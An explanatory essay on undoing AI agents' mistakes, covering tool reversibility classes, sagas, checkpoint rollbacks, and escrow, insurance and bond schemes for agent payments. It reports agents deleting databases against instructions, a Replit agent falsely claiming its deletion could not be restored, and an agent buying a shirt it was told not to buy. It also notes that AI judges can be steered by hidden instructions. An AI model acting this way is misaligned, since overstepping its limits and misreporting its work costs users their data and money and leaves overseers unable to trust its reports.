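The data came back on Sunday. Railway keeps extra copies at another site in case a data centre fails. Its chief executive told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that his team had restored the database 30 minutes after he contacted Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway already held deletions made on its website for 48 hours, but deletions ordered by a program took effect at once. Railway now holds those for 48 hours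 too.

Another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command eleven days earlier. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer asked whether any copy survived, and an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The customer may have got the data back later, but the reply suggests that support staff did not think customers could ask for the offsite copies. Crane's post had millions of views, which probably helped him get his data back.

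An agent that sends money can do damage that restoring a backup cannot undo. In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which had its own cryptocurrency wallet and social media account, received a message asking for money to treat a sick uncle. It sent all its LOBSTAR tokens, worth about $250,000, and later posted that it had meant to send $4, according to the crypto news site ForkLog. Restoring the agent's files would not have brought the tokens back, because the blockchain had already recorded the transfer.

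### When the agent is wrong about the damage

In July 2025 an agent made by the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that restoring the data would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back. He would have lost it if he had believed the agent. A Replit spokesperson quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* credited the platform's saved checkpoints for the recovery and said that the agent had made up its claim.

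Google's Gemini CLI agent made a worse mistake the same month. A user asked it to move files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It destroyed the files one by one by moving them to the nonexistent folder, and could not repair the damage because its record of their locations was wrong. Vanlightly concludes in *Remediation* that the errors that cause an agent's mistake can also spoil its attempt to fix the mistake, so recovery may need people or systems outside the agent. The PocketOS case supports this, since Railway's staff recovered the data from copies that the agent could not reach.

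These cases became news because something went badly wrong, so they don't show how often agents make such mistakes. But they suggest that recovery depends mostly on what somebody set up beforehand.

### Five classes of action

An agent acts through tools, which are commands such as "edit this file" or "send this message". Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tools by what it would take to recover from a call that works as intended. They applied their five classes to 536 tools for services such as GitHub and Stripe:

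| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---:|
| No effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changed | Act | 333 |
| Restorable | Putting back the recorded earlier state | Act, then tell somebody | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Other people's help, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | 39 |
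| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 |

An action counts as restorable only if it meets three requirements:

- Somebody has a full record of the earlier state.
- Whoever is acting already has the authority to put that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the change, received it or acted on it.

The PocketOS deletion met the first requirement because offsite copies existed. It failed the second because only Railway's staff could use them, and it had failed the third by Saturday, when renters arrived at the counter. Railway restored the database, but this did not undo the disruption to the rental companies that day.

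Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are in the irreversible class. That share overstates the danger in ordinary use, because the registry generally rates a tool by its broadest possible effect. A tool that can run any database command, for example, gets the rating of the worst command. Sending a message to an outsider also counts as irreversible, even if the message only confirms a meeting.

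The ratings are also drafts, written with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The review was hardly independent, because Sufi is one of the two authors and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI proposed them. The disagreements are still informative because some came from unsettled questions, such as whether to count people who might have noticed a change by accident.

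Some tools cannot have a single correct reversibility rating. Whether "close tab" is reversible, for example, depends on the page and the browser. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web page, closed the tab without saving and then reopened it. Text in a simple box came back in the Chromium and Firefox browsers they tested but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three.

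A rule that makes agents ask first also interrupts harmless work. The two researchers applied their policy to recorded test runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks such as customer service. In 1,209 harmless runs, the agent would have stopped to ask 1,904 times. Of the 770 runs in which it had completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a question. People who see that many questions may stop reading them, like the Citigroup trader who clicked past 711 warnings.

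Considering the size of the possible loss would also help. Confirming a meeting by email is irreversible but almost always harmless, while a mistaken purchase may be fully refundable and still leave a small firm without cash for a week. Waghmare and Sufi agree that reversibility cannot replace a judgment about severity.

### Restoring a file can erase a colleague's work

Suppose an agent wrongly rewrites the first paragraph of a report at 10:00, and a colleague improves the last paragraph at 11:00. If somebody notices the agent's mistake at noon and restores the copy saved at 9:59, they erase the colleague's work along with the mistake.

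Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing such an edit. The first restored the whole saved file, which erased the colleague's later work every time. The second restored the file only if nobody had changed it since, so it protected the colleague's work but left the mistake in place. The third compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs, but left the file unchanged when they were on the same line.

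Other undo commands failed in less obvious ways. In Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code, a command for undoing the latest change removed a colleague's newer change from the record and left the agent's in place. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had added to it later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the earlier state would have passed.

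Rolling back a blockchain causes the same problem on a larger scale. Snapshots, which are saved copies of a whole system at one moment, work best when somebody notices the mistake before other people have made many changes.

Recovery options also expire. Replit keeps seven days of history for live databases on one of its plans, according to its *Data recovery* guide, so a customer who notices a mistake after that is too late to use it. Restoring a scheduled backup replaces the current data, and Replit warns that recovering the replaced data requires help from its support staff.

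### Sagas and compensating actions

Database designers faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. A database usually treats a group of changes as one transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. A long transaction ties up records while it runs, and short jobs that need those records have to wait.

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones. Other people's transactions can run in between. If the sequence cannot finish, the system runs compensating transactions to make up for the steps already completed.

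*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to AI agents that plan and carry out tasks together. Each step Tⱼ has a compensating step Cⱼ. If Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that has opened a shop account and then placed an order has to cancel the order before it closes the account.

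Suppose an agent arranging a trip books a hotel for $600 and a train for $100, then finds that the flight is full. It cancels the train for an $80 refund, then the hotel for a $550 refund. The traveller has no unwanted bookings but has lost $70. Another guest may also have seen that the hotel was full and gone elsewhere, and cancelling the room does not bring that guest back.

The order of the steps matters. The software design site arc42 distinguishes steps that have a compensating action from the "pivot", the step after which the saga has to go forward. If the flight is non-refundable, it is the pivot, so the agent should book the refundable hotel and train first. After the flight, the agent should have left only steps it can retry until they work, such as adding the trip to a calendar.

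Sagas suit agents because many companies already offer the compensating actions, such as cancellations and refunds. The weak point is deciding which one to use. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes how SagaLLM relies on a language model to work out the details a compensating step needs, and warns that the model may make them up. An agent that gets a booking number wrong could cancel somebody's correct booking while trying to fix a bad one.

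An ordinary program can avoid much of this risk by recording how to undo each step as it acts. Avinash Rajeev of the consulting firm PwC told IT Brew that companies should let agents plan the work but use fixed scripts for critical tasks, and that each script should save an "undo file". For the hotel, the file would contain the booking number and the cancellation deadline. It would also have to include what the agent should do if the hotel refuses to cancel.

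### An agent's memory and the outside world

Many programs for building agents can save an agent's state and return to it later. This helps when an agent crashes or makes a mistake, but restoring the state does not necessarily undo the agent's actions.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's information, such as its notes and the conversation so far, from the changes it has made to the world. A developer can always return the information to an earlier point by deleting what came later. Whether anyone can reverse a change to the world depends on the change.

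Suppose an agent emails a client the wrong price at 2:00 and the developer later restores the agent to its state at 1:55. The client still has the email, but the agent has no record of sending it. The agent therefore cannot send a correction, and it may well send the client a second email with a different price.

Payments can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an agent sends Bob $500 and then crashes. The software restores it to a point just before the payment, so the agent pays Bob again. Banks guard against this by ignoring any payment whose reference number they have already received. An ordinary program would send the same number the second time, but an agent may generate a new one, and the bank then treats the repeat as a separate payment.

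In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a simulated bank to test what happens when an AI agent is restored to an earlier state. All ten trials with a restoration led to a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without one did. They also looked at 12 widely used programs for building agents and found that none guaranteed that an outside action would happen only once. Google's documentation for one of them warns that rewinding an agent does not undo its actions in other systems.

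One proposal is to keep a log of an agent's outside actions that survives when the agent is restored to an earlier state, and to check every new action against it. A language model would judge whether a new payment repeats an old one. The system had not yet been built, and the judgment can be hard. If the agent has already paid Bob $500 and the user owes him another $500, the model could block the second payment as a repeat.

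A log would also help with mistakes that go unnoticed for a while. Suppose somebody enters the wrong bank account for a supplier in an agent's memory on Monday, and the agent pays six invoices to it by Friday. Correcting the entry protects later payments, but to recover the earlier ones, somebody has to know which payments relied on the wrong account. Most agent systems don't track this, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously. Rollback was the rarest ability the survey looked at, and undoing outside effects such as payments was even rarer than other kinds of rollback.

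### An order for custom-cut steel

Shipped goods get harder to send back at each stage. Suppose a builder needs 100 steel beams, each 4.3 metres long. Its AI agent swaps two digits and orders them at 3.4 metres, for $20,000 plus $1,000 for delivery. Once the supplier has cut them, it could sell them to somebody else for $12,000. All the figures are invented:

| When the builder notices | What happens | How the cost adds up | Builder's cost |
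|---|---|---|---:|
| Before cutting | Supplier cancels the order | Cancellation fee | $200 |
| After cutting, before loading | Supplier keeps the beams | $8,000 lost value | $8,000 |
| In transit | Truck turns back | $8,000 + $1,000 delivery + $500 for the trip back | $9,500 |
| After delivery | Supplier accepts a return | $8,000 + $2,000 for both trips + $500 handling | $10,500 |
| After delivery, no return allowed | Builder stores the beams and resells them for $9,000 | $21,000 + $500 storage − $9,000 | $12,500 |
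| After delivery, no buyer | Builder sells them as scrap for $4,000 | $21,000 − $4,000 | $17,000 |

The builder also has to wait for the right beams. If that takes three days and an idle crew costs $2,000 a day, the wait may add $6,000 to every row except the first.

Cutting the steel may take the supplier an hour, but it raises the cost of undoing the order from $200 to $8,000. Days of transport and handling then add only $2,500 if the supplier accepts a return. Cancelling before the steel is cut comes close to a true reversal, but afterwards the builder can only choose among compensating actions.

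If a bank reversed the builder's $21,000 payment, the beams would still be too short, and the supplier would bear the loss even though it had cut exactly what the agent ordered. A court would face the same difficulty if it set the contract aside for mistake, as Mance would have done in the Quoine case.

If the agent had made the opposite mistake and ordered 4.3 metres instead of 3.4, the builder could have cut 90 centimetres off each beam and lost only some steel and a day's work. An agent would need to know something about steel to recognise that beams that are too short are more expensive to fix, because nothing in the ordering tool would show this.

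The best time to check the order is therefore just before the cut. The supplier could ask a person at the builder's office to confirm the length, or cut one beam and send its measurements. If that beam is wrong, the loss is about $80. In either case, somebody has to compare the length with the original drawing. If the agent compares it with its own order, the two will match at 3.4 metres, just as two banks' records match when both contain the same wrong price.

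### Physical acts with no inverse

A command can be easy to reverse even when its effect is not. Suppose an agent that manages a clinic's electricity switches off a refrigerator full of vaccines at 10 p.m. to save power. Staff switch it back on at 6 a.m. and it works as before, but the vaccines have spoiled. If staff had switched it back on after five minutes, the vaccines would probably have been fine.

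Exchanges can extend the deadline for cancelling trades, and cloud companies can keep deleted data for longer, but nobody can extend the time that vaccines last in a warm refrigerator. For physical acts, people have to fit their checks to a deadline they cannot change, so a clinic needs an alarm that wakes somebody within the hour.

Money can make up for some of these losses. If new vaccines cost $15,000 and arrive the next day, the clinic is worse off by $15,000 and a day of cancelled appointments. Money is a much poorer substitute when an agent directs a machine to cut down a 300-year-old oak. If an agent gives a patient the wrong drug, a doctor may be able to give an antidote. The antidote is a compensating action, but it only works if given in time, and it may do harm of its own.

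Waghmare and Sufi classify changes to physical things as "hard to recover" and destruction that nobody can repair as irreversible. An action gets the highest class that applies, so felling an oak is irreversible. Their rule would make a warehouse robot ask before it moved a box between shelves, though it could move the box back. It would be more practical to let the robot move boxes freely and make it ask before it cuts, heats, mixes or discards anything.

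Software limits are weak protection if the agent can get around them. Crane's agent had instructions not to take destructive actions but deleted the database anyway. The clinic could wire the vaccine refrigerator to a circuit the agent does not control. The agent would save slightly less electricity, but its mistakes could no longer spoil the vaccines.

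## Escrow, holding periods and refunds for purchases by AI agents

Payment systems can limit losses from an AI agent's mistakes by holding the payment until somebody has checked the purchase. Several groups published designs for this in 2026. But the simplest way for an agent to pay with a stablecoin gives the seller the money immediately.

### Paying two cents for a forecast

x402 is a protocol that lets programs buy things from websites. Its name comes from 402, the web's code for "Payment Required". Suppose an agent needs a weather forecast that costs two cents. The steps below follow Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*:

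1. The agent asks a website for the forecast.
2. The website replies with the code 402, its price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs a permission to move two cents of USDC, a dollar stablecoin, to that address.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and submits the permission to a blockchain, which moves the money.
5. The website sends the forecast.

Each payment permission that an agent signs has a number that works only once, so nobody can reuse the permission to charge the agent again. But an agent that signs two permissions by mistake still pays twice.

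In this direct form, the seller can spend the money as soon as the blockchain records the transfer. If the forecast is for the wrong city, the agent can only ask the seller to send a new payment back. That is a reasonable risk for two cents, but few people would buy a $2,000 flight this way.

In the escrow form, the money goes to a program that holds it, as in the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system for hiring agents. The client opens a job that names the provider, the budget, a deadline and, optionally, an evaluator. The client's x402 payment then goes into an escrow that all jobs share. If the job succeeds, the escrow pays the provider, minus fees. If the job fails or the deadline passes, the client gets the money back. x402 only carries the money into the escrow, and someone has to decide separately whether the job succeeded.

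### Few working agents, many doubtful reviews

Xiong and colleagues also measured how people use ERC-8004, a standard that lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain and others review it. Between its launch in late January 2026 and 13 May, people registered 173,473 agents on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. These add up to roughly 12,000 agents, whose listed services may not work.

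The reviews were even less informative. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses, so they cannot have paid for an agent's work through x402. The researchers flagged 90.6% of Base reviewers as probably coordinated because their wallets were first funded from a shared source, though this does not prove that one person controls the wallets. Without the flagged reviews, 87% of the rated agents on Base had none. Raising an agent's average score above 90 typically took one extra review, which cost about a quarter of a cent.

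The sums were also small. The median agent on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received 70 cents. Only 669 reviews there identified a specific x402 payment, and 668 of those payments had gone into the Agent Commerce Protocol's escrow. People evidently use the escrow, but it's hard to tell how often, since more than 99% of reviews included no proof of payment. ERC-8004 also provides for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had deployed these checks on any of the three blockchains.

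### Holding back the fee

In April 2026, *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues) proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, which separates the fee for a job from any money the agent handles on the user's behalf.

In their example, a user called Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. His assistant, an AI agent, offers another agent 50 cents to do it. That agent asks for $2, and they agree. The fee then goes through these steps:

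1. Both sides sign an agreement that sets out the task, the deadline, the fee and how somebody will judge the result.
2. Andy's assistant locks the $2 in escrow.
3. The service agent does the work and submits evidence, in this case a bank receipt.
4. An evaluator compares the evidence with the agreement.
5. If the work passes, the escrow releases the $2 to the service agent. If it fails, Andy gets the $2 back.

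This is enough for a job such as making slides, where a buyer who gets nothing useful mainly loses time. It does not protect Andy's $10, because the service agent needs that money before there is any result to judge.

### Insuring the money the agent handles

For the $10, the standard adds an underwriter, a firm that covers the loss in return for a premium. In the example, the underwriter charges Andy 20 cents and requires the service agent to post $1 of collateral. Andy has to approve the premium himself. If he declines it, or the service agent refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if Andy accepts the whole risk.

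Assuming the cover is for the full $10, the gains and losses are:

| Outcome | Andy | Service agent's owner | Underwriter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The exchange succeeds | −$2.20 | +$2.00 | +$0.20 |
| The agent loses the $10, with cover | −$0.20 | −$1.00 | −$8.80 |
| The agent loses the $10, without cover | −$10.00 | $0.00 | – |

At that price, the underwriter breaks even only if about one job in 45 fails. In general, if *M* is the amount at risk, *D* the collateral, *p* the estimated chance of failure and *λ* the underwriter's markup, the premium is:

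p × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

For $1,000 with $400 of collateral, a 10% chance of failure and a 20% markup, that comes to $72.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. Users bought cover when they expected to lose more than the premium. With no markup, users insured 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter finished with a balance of −1,412. At a 100% markup, they insured only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. The underwriter stayed solvent at every markup of 10% or more.

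These results assume that the underwriter knows each agent's true failure rate. When it missed all the risk, it charged nothing for cover, users insured 82% of jobs, and its balance fell to −67,483. Underwriters would need data on failure rates, and ERC-8004's reviews would be a poor source.

The 61% also overstates the benefit of the cover, because the simulation did not count premiums as part of users' losses. With no markup, premiums are meant to equal the underwriter's payouts, so users as a group fund that part of their compensation themselves. The rest comes from the service agents' collateral, which shifts those losses from users to the agents. Users with cover also avoid losing $1,000 at once.

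### Deadlines, provisional payments and bonds

*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) adapts the way card payments work to a hotel booking. The buyer authorises the payment, which locks the money in escrow. Once the hotel confirms the room, the system releases the money to the hotel. If the guest cancels later, the hotel's own rules determine the refund.

The protocol's main addition is a rule that stops confirmations a few minutes before the buyer can reclaim the money from escrow. Without this rule, suppose the buyer can take the money back from 5:30 p.m., but the hotel can confirm the room until 6:00. A hotel that confirms at 5:40 could commit the room after the buyer has already taken the money back. If the company running the system disappears, the buyer can still reclaim the money after the deadline.

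de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, proposed a provisional period of variable length. A payment becomes final only when the evidence is strong enough, the automated and human checkers are confident enough, no serious disagreement among them remains and the time for appeals has run out. Until then, the payment system must be able to reverse it. A direct x402 payment cannot meet that requirement, so something would have to hold the money first.

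*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) covers damage other than a bad purchase, such as an agent deleting too many database records. In its scheme, the agent's operator posts a bond beforehand. If something goes wrong, the operator restores what it can, and the bond pays for the remaining harm up to a cap. In simulations, this left about half as much uncompensated harm as recovery without a bond.

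An ordinary escrow company with the same payout rule achieved exactly the same reduction. The blockchain version is worth its complexity only if the parties do not trust such a company to pay. The bond also excludes irreversible transfers, so it would not have covered the $250,000 in tokens that the agent Lobstar Wilde gave away.

Most of these systems are still proposals:

| System | What it does | Status in late 2026 |
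|---|---|---|
| x402, direct form | Pays the seller at once | In use |
| Agent Commerce Protocol | Holds the payment until the job succeeds or expires | In use |
| Agentic Risk Standard | Holds the fee and insures other money | Public code and a simulation |
| Agentic Settlement Protocol | Authorises, captures and refunds | Draft, with no measured results |
| RAILS | Keeps payments provisional | Specification |
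| Bonded Recourse | Pays for damage from a bond | Prototype on a test network |

Mohammadkhani and colleagues note that x402 reports hundreds of millions of payments. They also build on an existing escrow contract from Coinbase and Shopify, so the basic steps of locking, paying and refunding are not new. Chandler Fang, a co-author of the Agentic Risk Standard whose company hosts its code, called the paper "the first step" in a comment to Fortune quoted by Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*

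### Who decides whether the seller delivered?

An escrow protects the buyer only if the decision to release the money is sound. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their system, which relies, for shipped goods, on a signed record that the seller's software reported a shipment. If a clerk marks a parcel as shipped but leaves it on a shelf, the record still accurately shows what the software reported, even though the buyer has received nothing.

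They suggest giving buyers 24 hours to challenge such a record, 72 hours for services such as repairs, and no time limit for approving freelance work. A parcel that takes three days to arrive would come after the 24-hour window had closed, so its buyer would have to rely on the seller's returns policy, which the protocol carries out but does not set.

An AI model could judge the work instead, but de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan warn that such judges tend to favour longer answers and can be manipulated by instructions hidden in the material they read, which could include a report from a dishonest seller. Human judges are harder to trick this way, but they cost more and don't always agree.

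Even a perfect judge would miss some of the worst mistakes, because escrow protects buyers from sellers who don't do what they agreed to, but not from agents that agree to the wrong thing. If a builder's agent orders steel beams of the wrong length and the seller delivers them, the delivery matches the agreement and the escrow releases the money.

### What locked money costs

A shop that sells $10,000 of goods a day and waits 30 days for each payment always has $300,000 tied up. At 9% interest, that costs $27,000 a year, or about 0.7% of its sales. If its profit margin were 2%, it would lose more than a third of its profit. With a one-day wait, the cost would fall to $900 a year.

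The Agentic Settlement Protocol reduces this cost by paying the seller after delivery and holding back only part of the money until the refund period ends. It would hold back more from new sellers and those with many cancellations. The company running the system covers refunds that a seller cannot pay, so it also limits how much each seller can owe. It has to count offers toward that limit as soon as it makes them. Otherwise, a seller who has used $90,000 of a $100,000 limit could receive a hundred $1,000 orders at once and end up at $190,000.

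Bonds can be expensive as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a $10,000 bond for damage capped at $1,000 per claim. When failures were independent, anything above $1,000 went unused. The extra money helped when many actions failed together, covering bursts of eight failures but not sixteen. An operator therefore has to lock up money for an event that may never happen, or accept that the bond will run short when the most people need it.

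### When a false claim pays

The Agentic Risk Standard's simulation assumed that everybody told the truth about failures. Suppose one person secretly controls both the buyer and the service agent. The buyer hands over $1,000 and pays the $72 premium, and the agent posts $400 in collateral. The agent then pretends to have lost the $1,000. The buyer receives $1,000 in compensation, $400 from the agent's collateral and $600 from the underwriter. The person still has the original $1,000, so they have made $528, which is the underwriter's $600 minus the premium.

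Collateral of $1,000 would remove the profit, but an honest agent would then have to lock up as much as it handles. The underwriter could instead require evidence from a bank or exchange that neither party controls. That should work for a currency exchange, but less well when the agent can deliberately lose the money to an accomplice in a real trade.

Bonded Recourse pays outsiders to catch false claims. A claimant puts down a deposit, and anyone who thinks the claim is false can put down another. The winner takes the loser's deposit. If both deposits are *b* and checking a claim costs *c*, a challenge is worth making only if the chance that the claim is false is above:

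(1 + c/b) / 2

That figure is 55% when deposits are $100 and checking costs $10. It rises to 100% when deposits are only $10, so nobody has a reason to check. Small false claims may therefore be safe to make unless software can check them almost for free.

The simulated system depended heavily on its challengers. When nobody challenged inflated claims, unpaid losses rose to about five times their normal level. When challengers colluded, the system wrongly rejected 58% of claims. These were deliberately chosen worst cases, but a new market with few participants could easily have too few honest challengers.

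### More purchases than people can review

Suppose agents make a million purchases a day, people dispute 1% of them, and each dispute takes a reviewer ten minutes. Reviewing those 10,000 daily disputes would take more than 200 full-time reviewers. At $30 an hour, each review would cost $5, about seven times what the median agent on Base had earned in total.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists ways such systems can fail, including oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene. RAILS is designed to avoid this by matching the check to the stakes. Cheap, familiar jobs get one automatic check and settle immediately, while the riskiest jobs need several checkers, a person and full collateral.

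Reviewing only large purchases makes sense for the same reason that banks hold only suspicious payments. But an agent that wastes 70 cents ten thousand times loses $7,000 without making any purchase large enough to be reviewed, so it also needs a limit on its total spending.

### What a signed permission can prove

Google's Agent Payments Protocol addresses a different part of the problem by recording what the user authorized. If the user is present, she signs her approval of a particular basket of goods. If she is away, she signs a permission in advance with limits such as a maximum price. The payment company also receives a record that an agent was involved.

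These records can show that she approved a $30 shirt, but the protocol holds no money and has no procedure for refunds. Hua and colleagues explain that it has to work alongside a system that can return the $30, such as an escrow.

The records are useful when an agent acts without permission. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it to find one but not buy it. The shop has a valid order, the payment company has a valid charge, and the AI company has the instruction not to buy, but nothing connects the three records. If the shop's computer had received a signed limit that ruled out purchases, it could have refused the order.

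A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026 would generally require certain agents to keep records of what they do for users. It would not expressly require records that connect all the companies involved, so it might leave the shirt's owner in much the same position.

Signatures help less when the agent stays within its limits but chooses badly. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent booking a family holiday with a budget of $5,000. The agent stays under budget but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. The signed permission proves that the agent was allowed to spend the money, and it may make the family's complaint harder to win.

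### Disputing an agent's purchase on a card

Card networks can already return money through chargebacks, but the usual grounds do not fit well when an agent books a family's flights for the wrong weekend. The family approved the spending, and the airline supplied the flights that the agent ordered.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, avoids much of this problem by requiring the user to approve each purchase before an agent pays the shop. According to Wagman, users keep their existing card protections, and shops remain responsible for delivery and returns. Approval should prevent some mistakes, but it probably also weakens a later complaint, since the user had a chance to notice the date.

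There is no settled rule on who pays when an agent misjudges what its user wanted. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. A New York enforcement attorney on the panel thought AI companies should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

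That seems right when the instructions were clear. The AI company is best placed to prevent the error, and UK banks appear to have worked harder against fraud once they had to pay for it. Wagman suggests deciding in advance which party could prevent each kind of harm most cheaply. If the instruction was "book somewhere nice near the beach", that may be the user, who could have said how near. An AI company that had to refund every disappointing hotel would also attract false complaints, and would probably go back to asking for approval every time.

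### A chain of 1,440 payments

Refunds become harder when agents spend money quickly. Suppose an agent pays $100 for useless data. The seller's agent spends the $100 a minute later, and each later recipient does the same. If the buyer has 24 hours to complain, up to 1,440 later payments may depend on the first.

The number of later payments grows much faster if recipients split the money. If each recipient sends half to each of two others every minute, there are 2,046 later payments after ten minutes, the smallest about ten cents.

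To unwind the single chain, somebody would have to get the money back from every recipient. If each has a 99.9% chance of being able to return it, the chance that all 1,440 can is about 24%. If each has a 99% chance, the chance that all can falls to about one in two million. Most of the later buyers were presumably happy with what they bought, and they cannot return some of it, such as a forecast they have already used.

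Compensating the buyer takes a single $100 payment and leaves the other 1,440 transactions in place. The Agentic Settlement Protocol compensates buyers this way once the seller has been paid. It takes the refund first from the seller's account, then from money it has held back from the seller, and finally from the operator's own fund. The data seller therefore still bears the loss if it has spent the $100 but has other income, while the operator bears it if the seller has disappeared.

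The operator could avoid the chain by holding every payment for 24 hours. But the same $100 would then pay for one purchase a day instead of 1,440, so the agents would need $144,000 to trade as much. The delay model for bank transfers leaves out most of this cost.

If one payment in a thousand goes wrong and sellers never return the money, a fee of ten cents on each $100 would cover the refunds, but not false claims or administration. For small, unrelated mistakes, paying refunds from such a fee is clearly better than reversing the chain of transactions or holding every payment.

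Paying refunds out of fee income works much less well when many agents make the same mistake. If a faulty update makes 10,000 agents buy the useless data for $100 each on the same afternoon, the refunds come to $1 million, which is the fee income from ten million payments of $100. Holding the seller's money would help here, because a program could detect that a previously unknown seller had taken in $1 million in an afternoon and stop the payments before the seller's agent had spent much of it.
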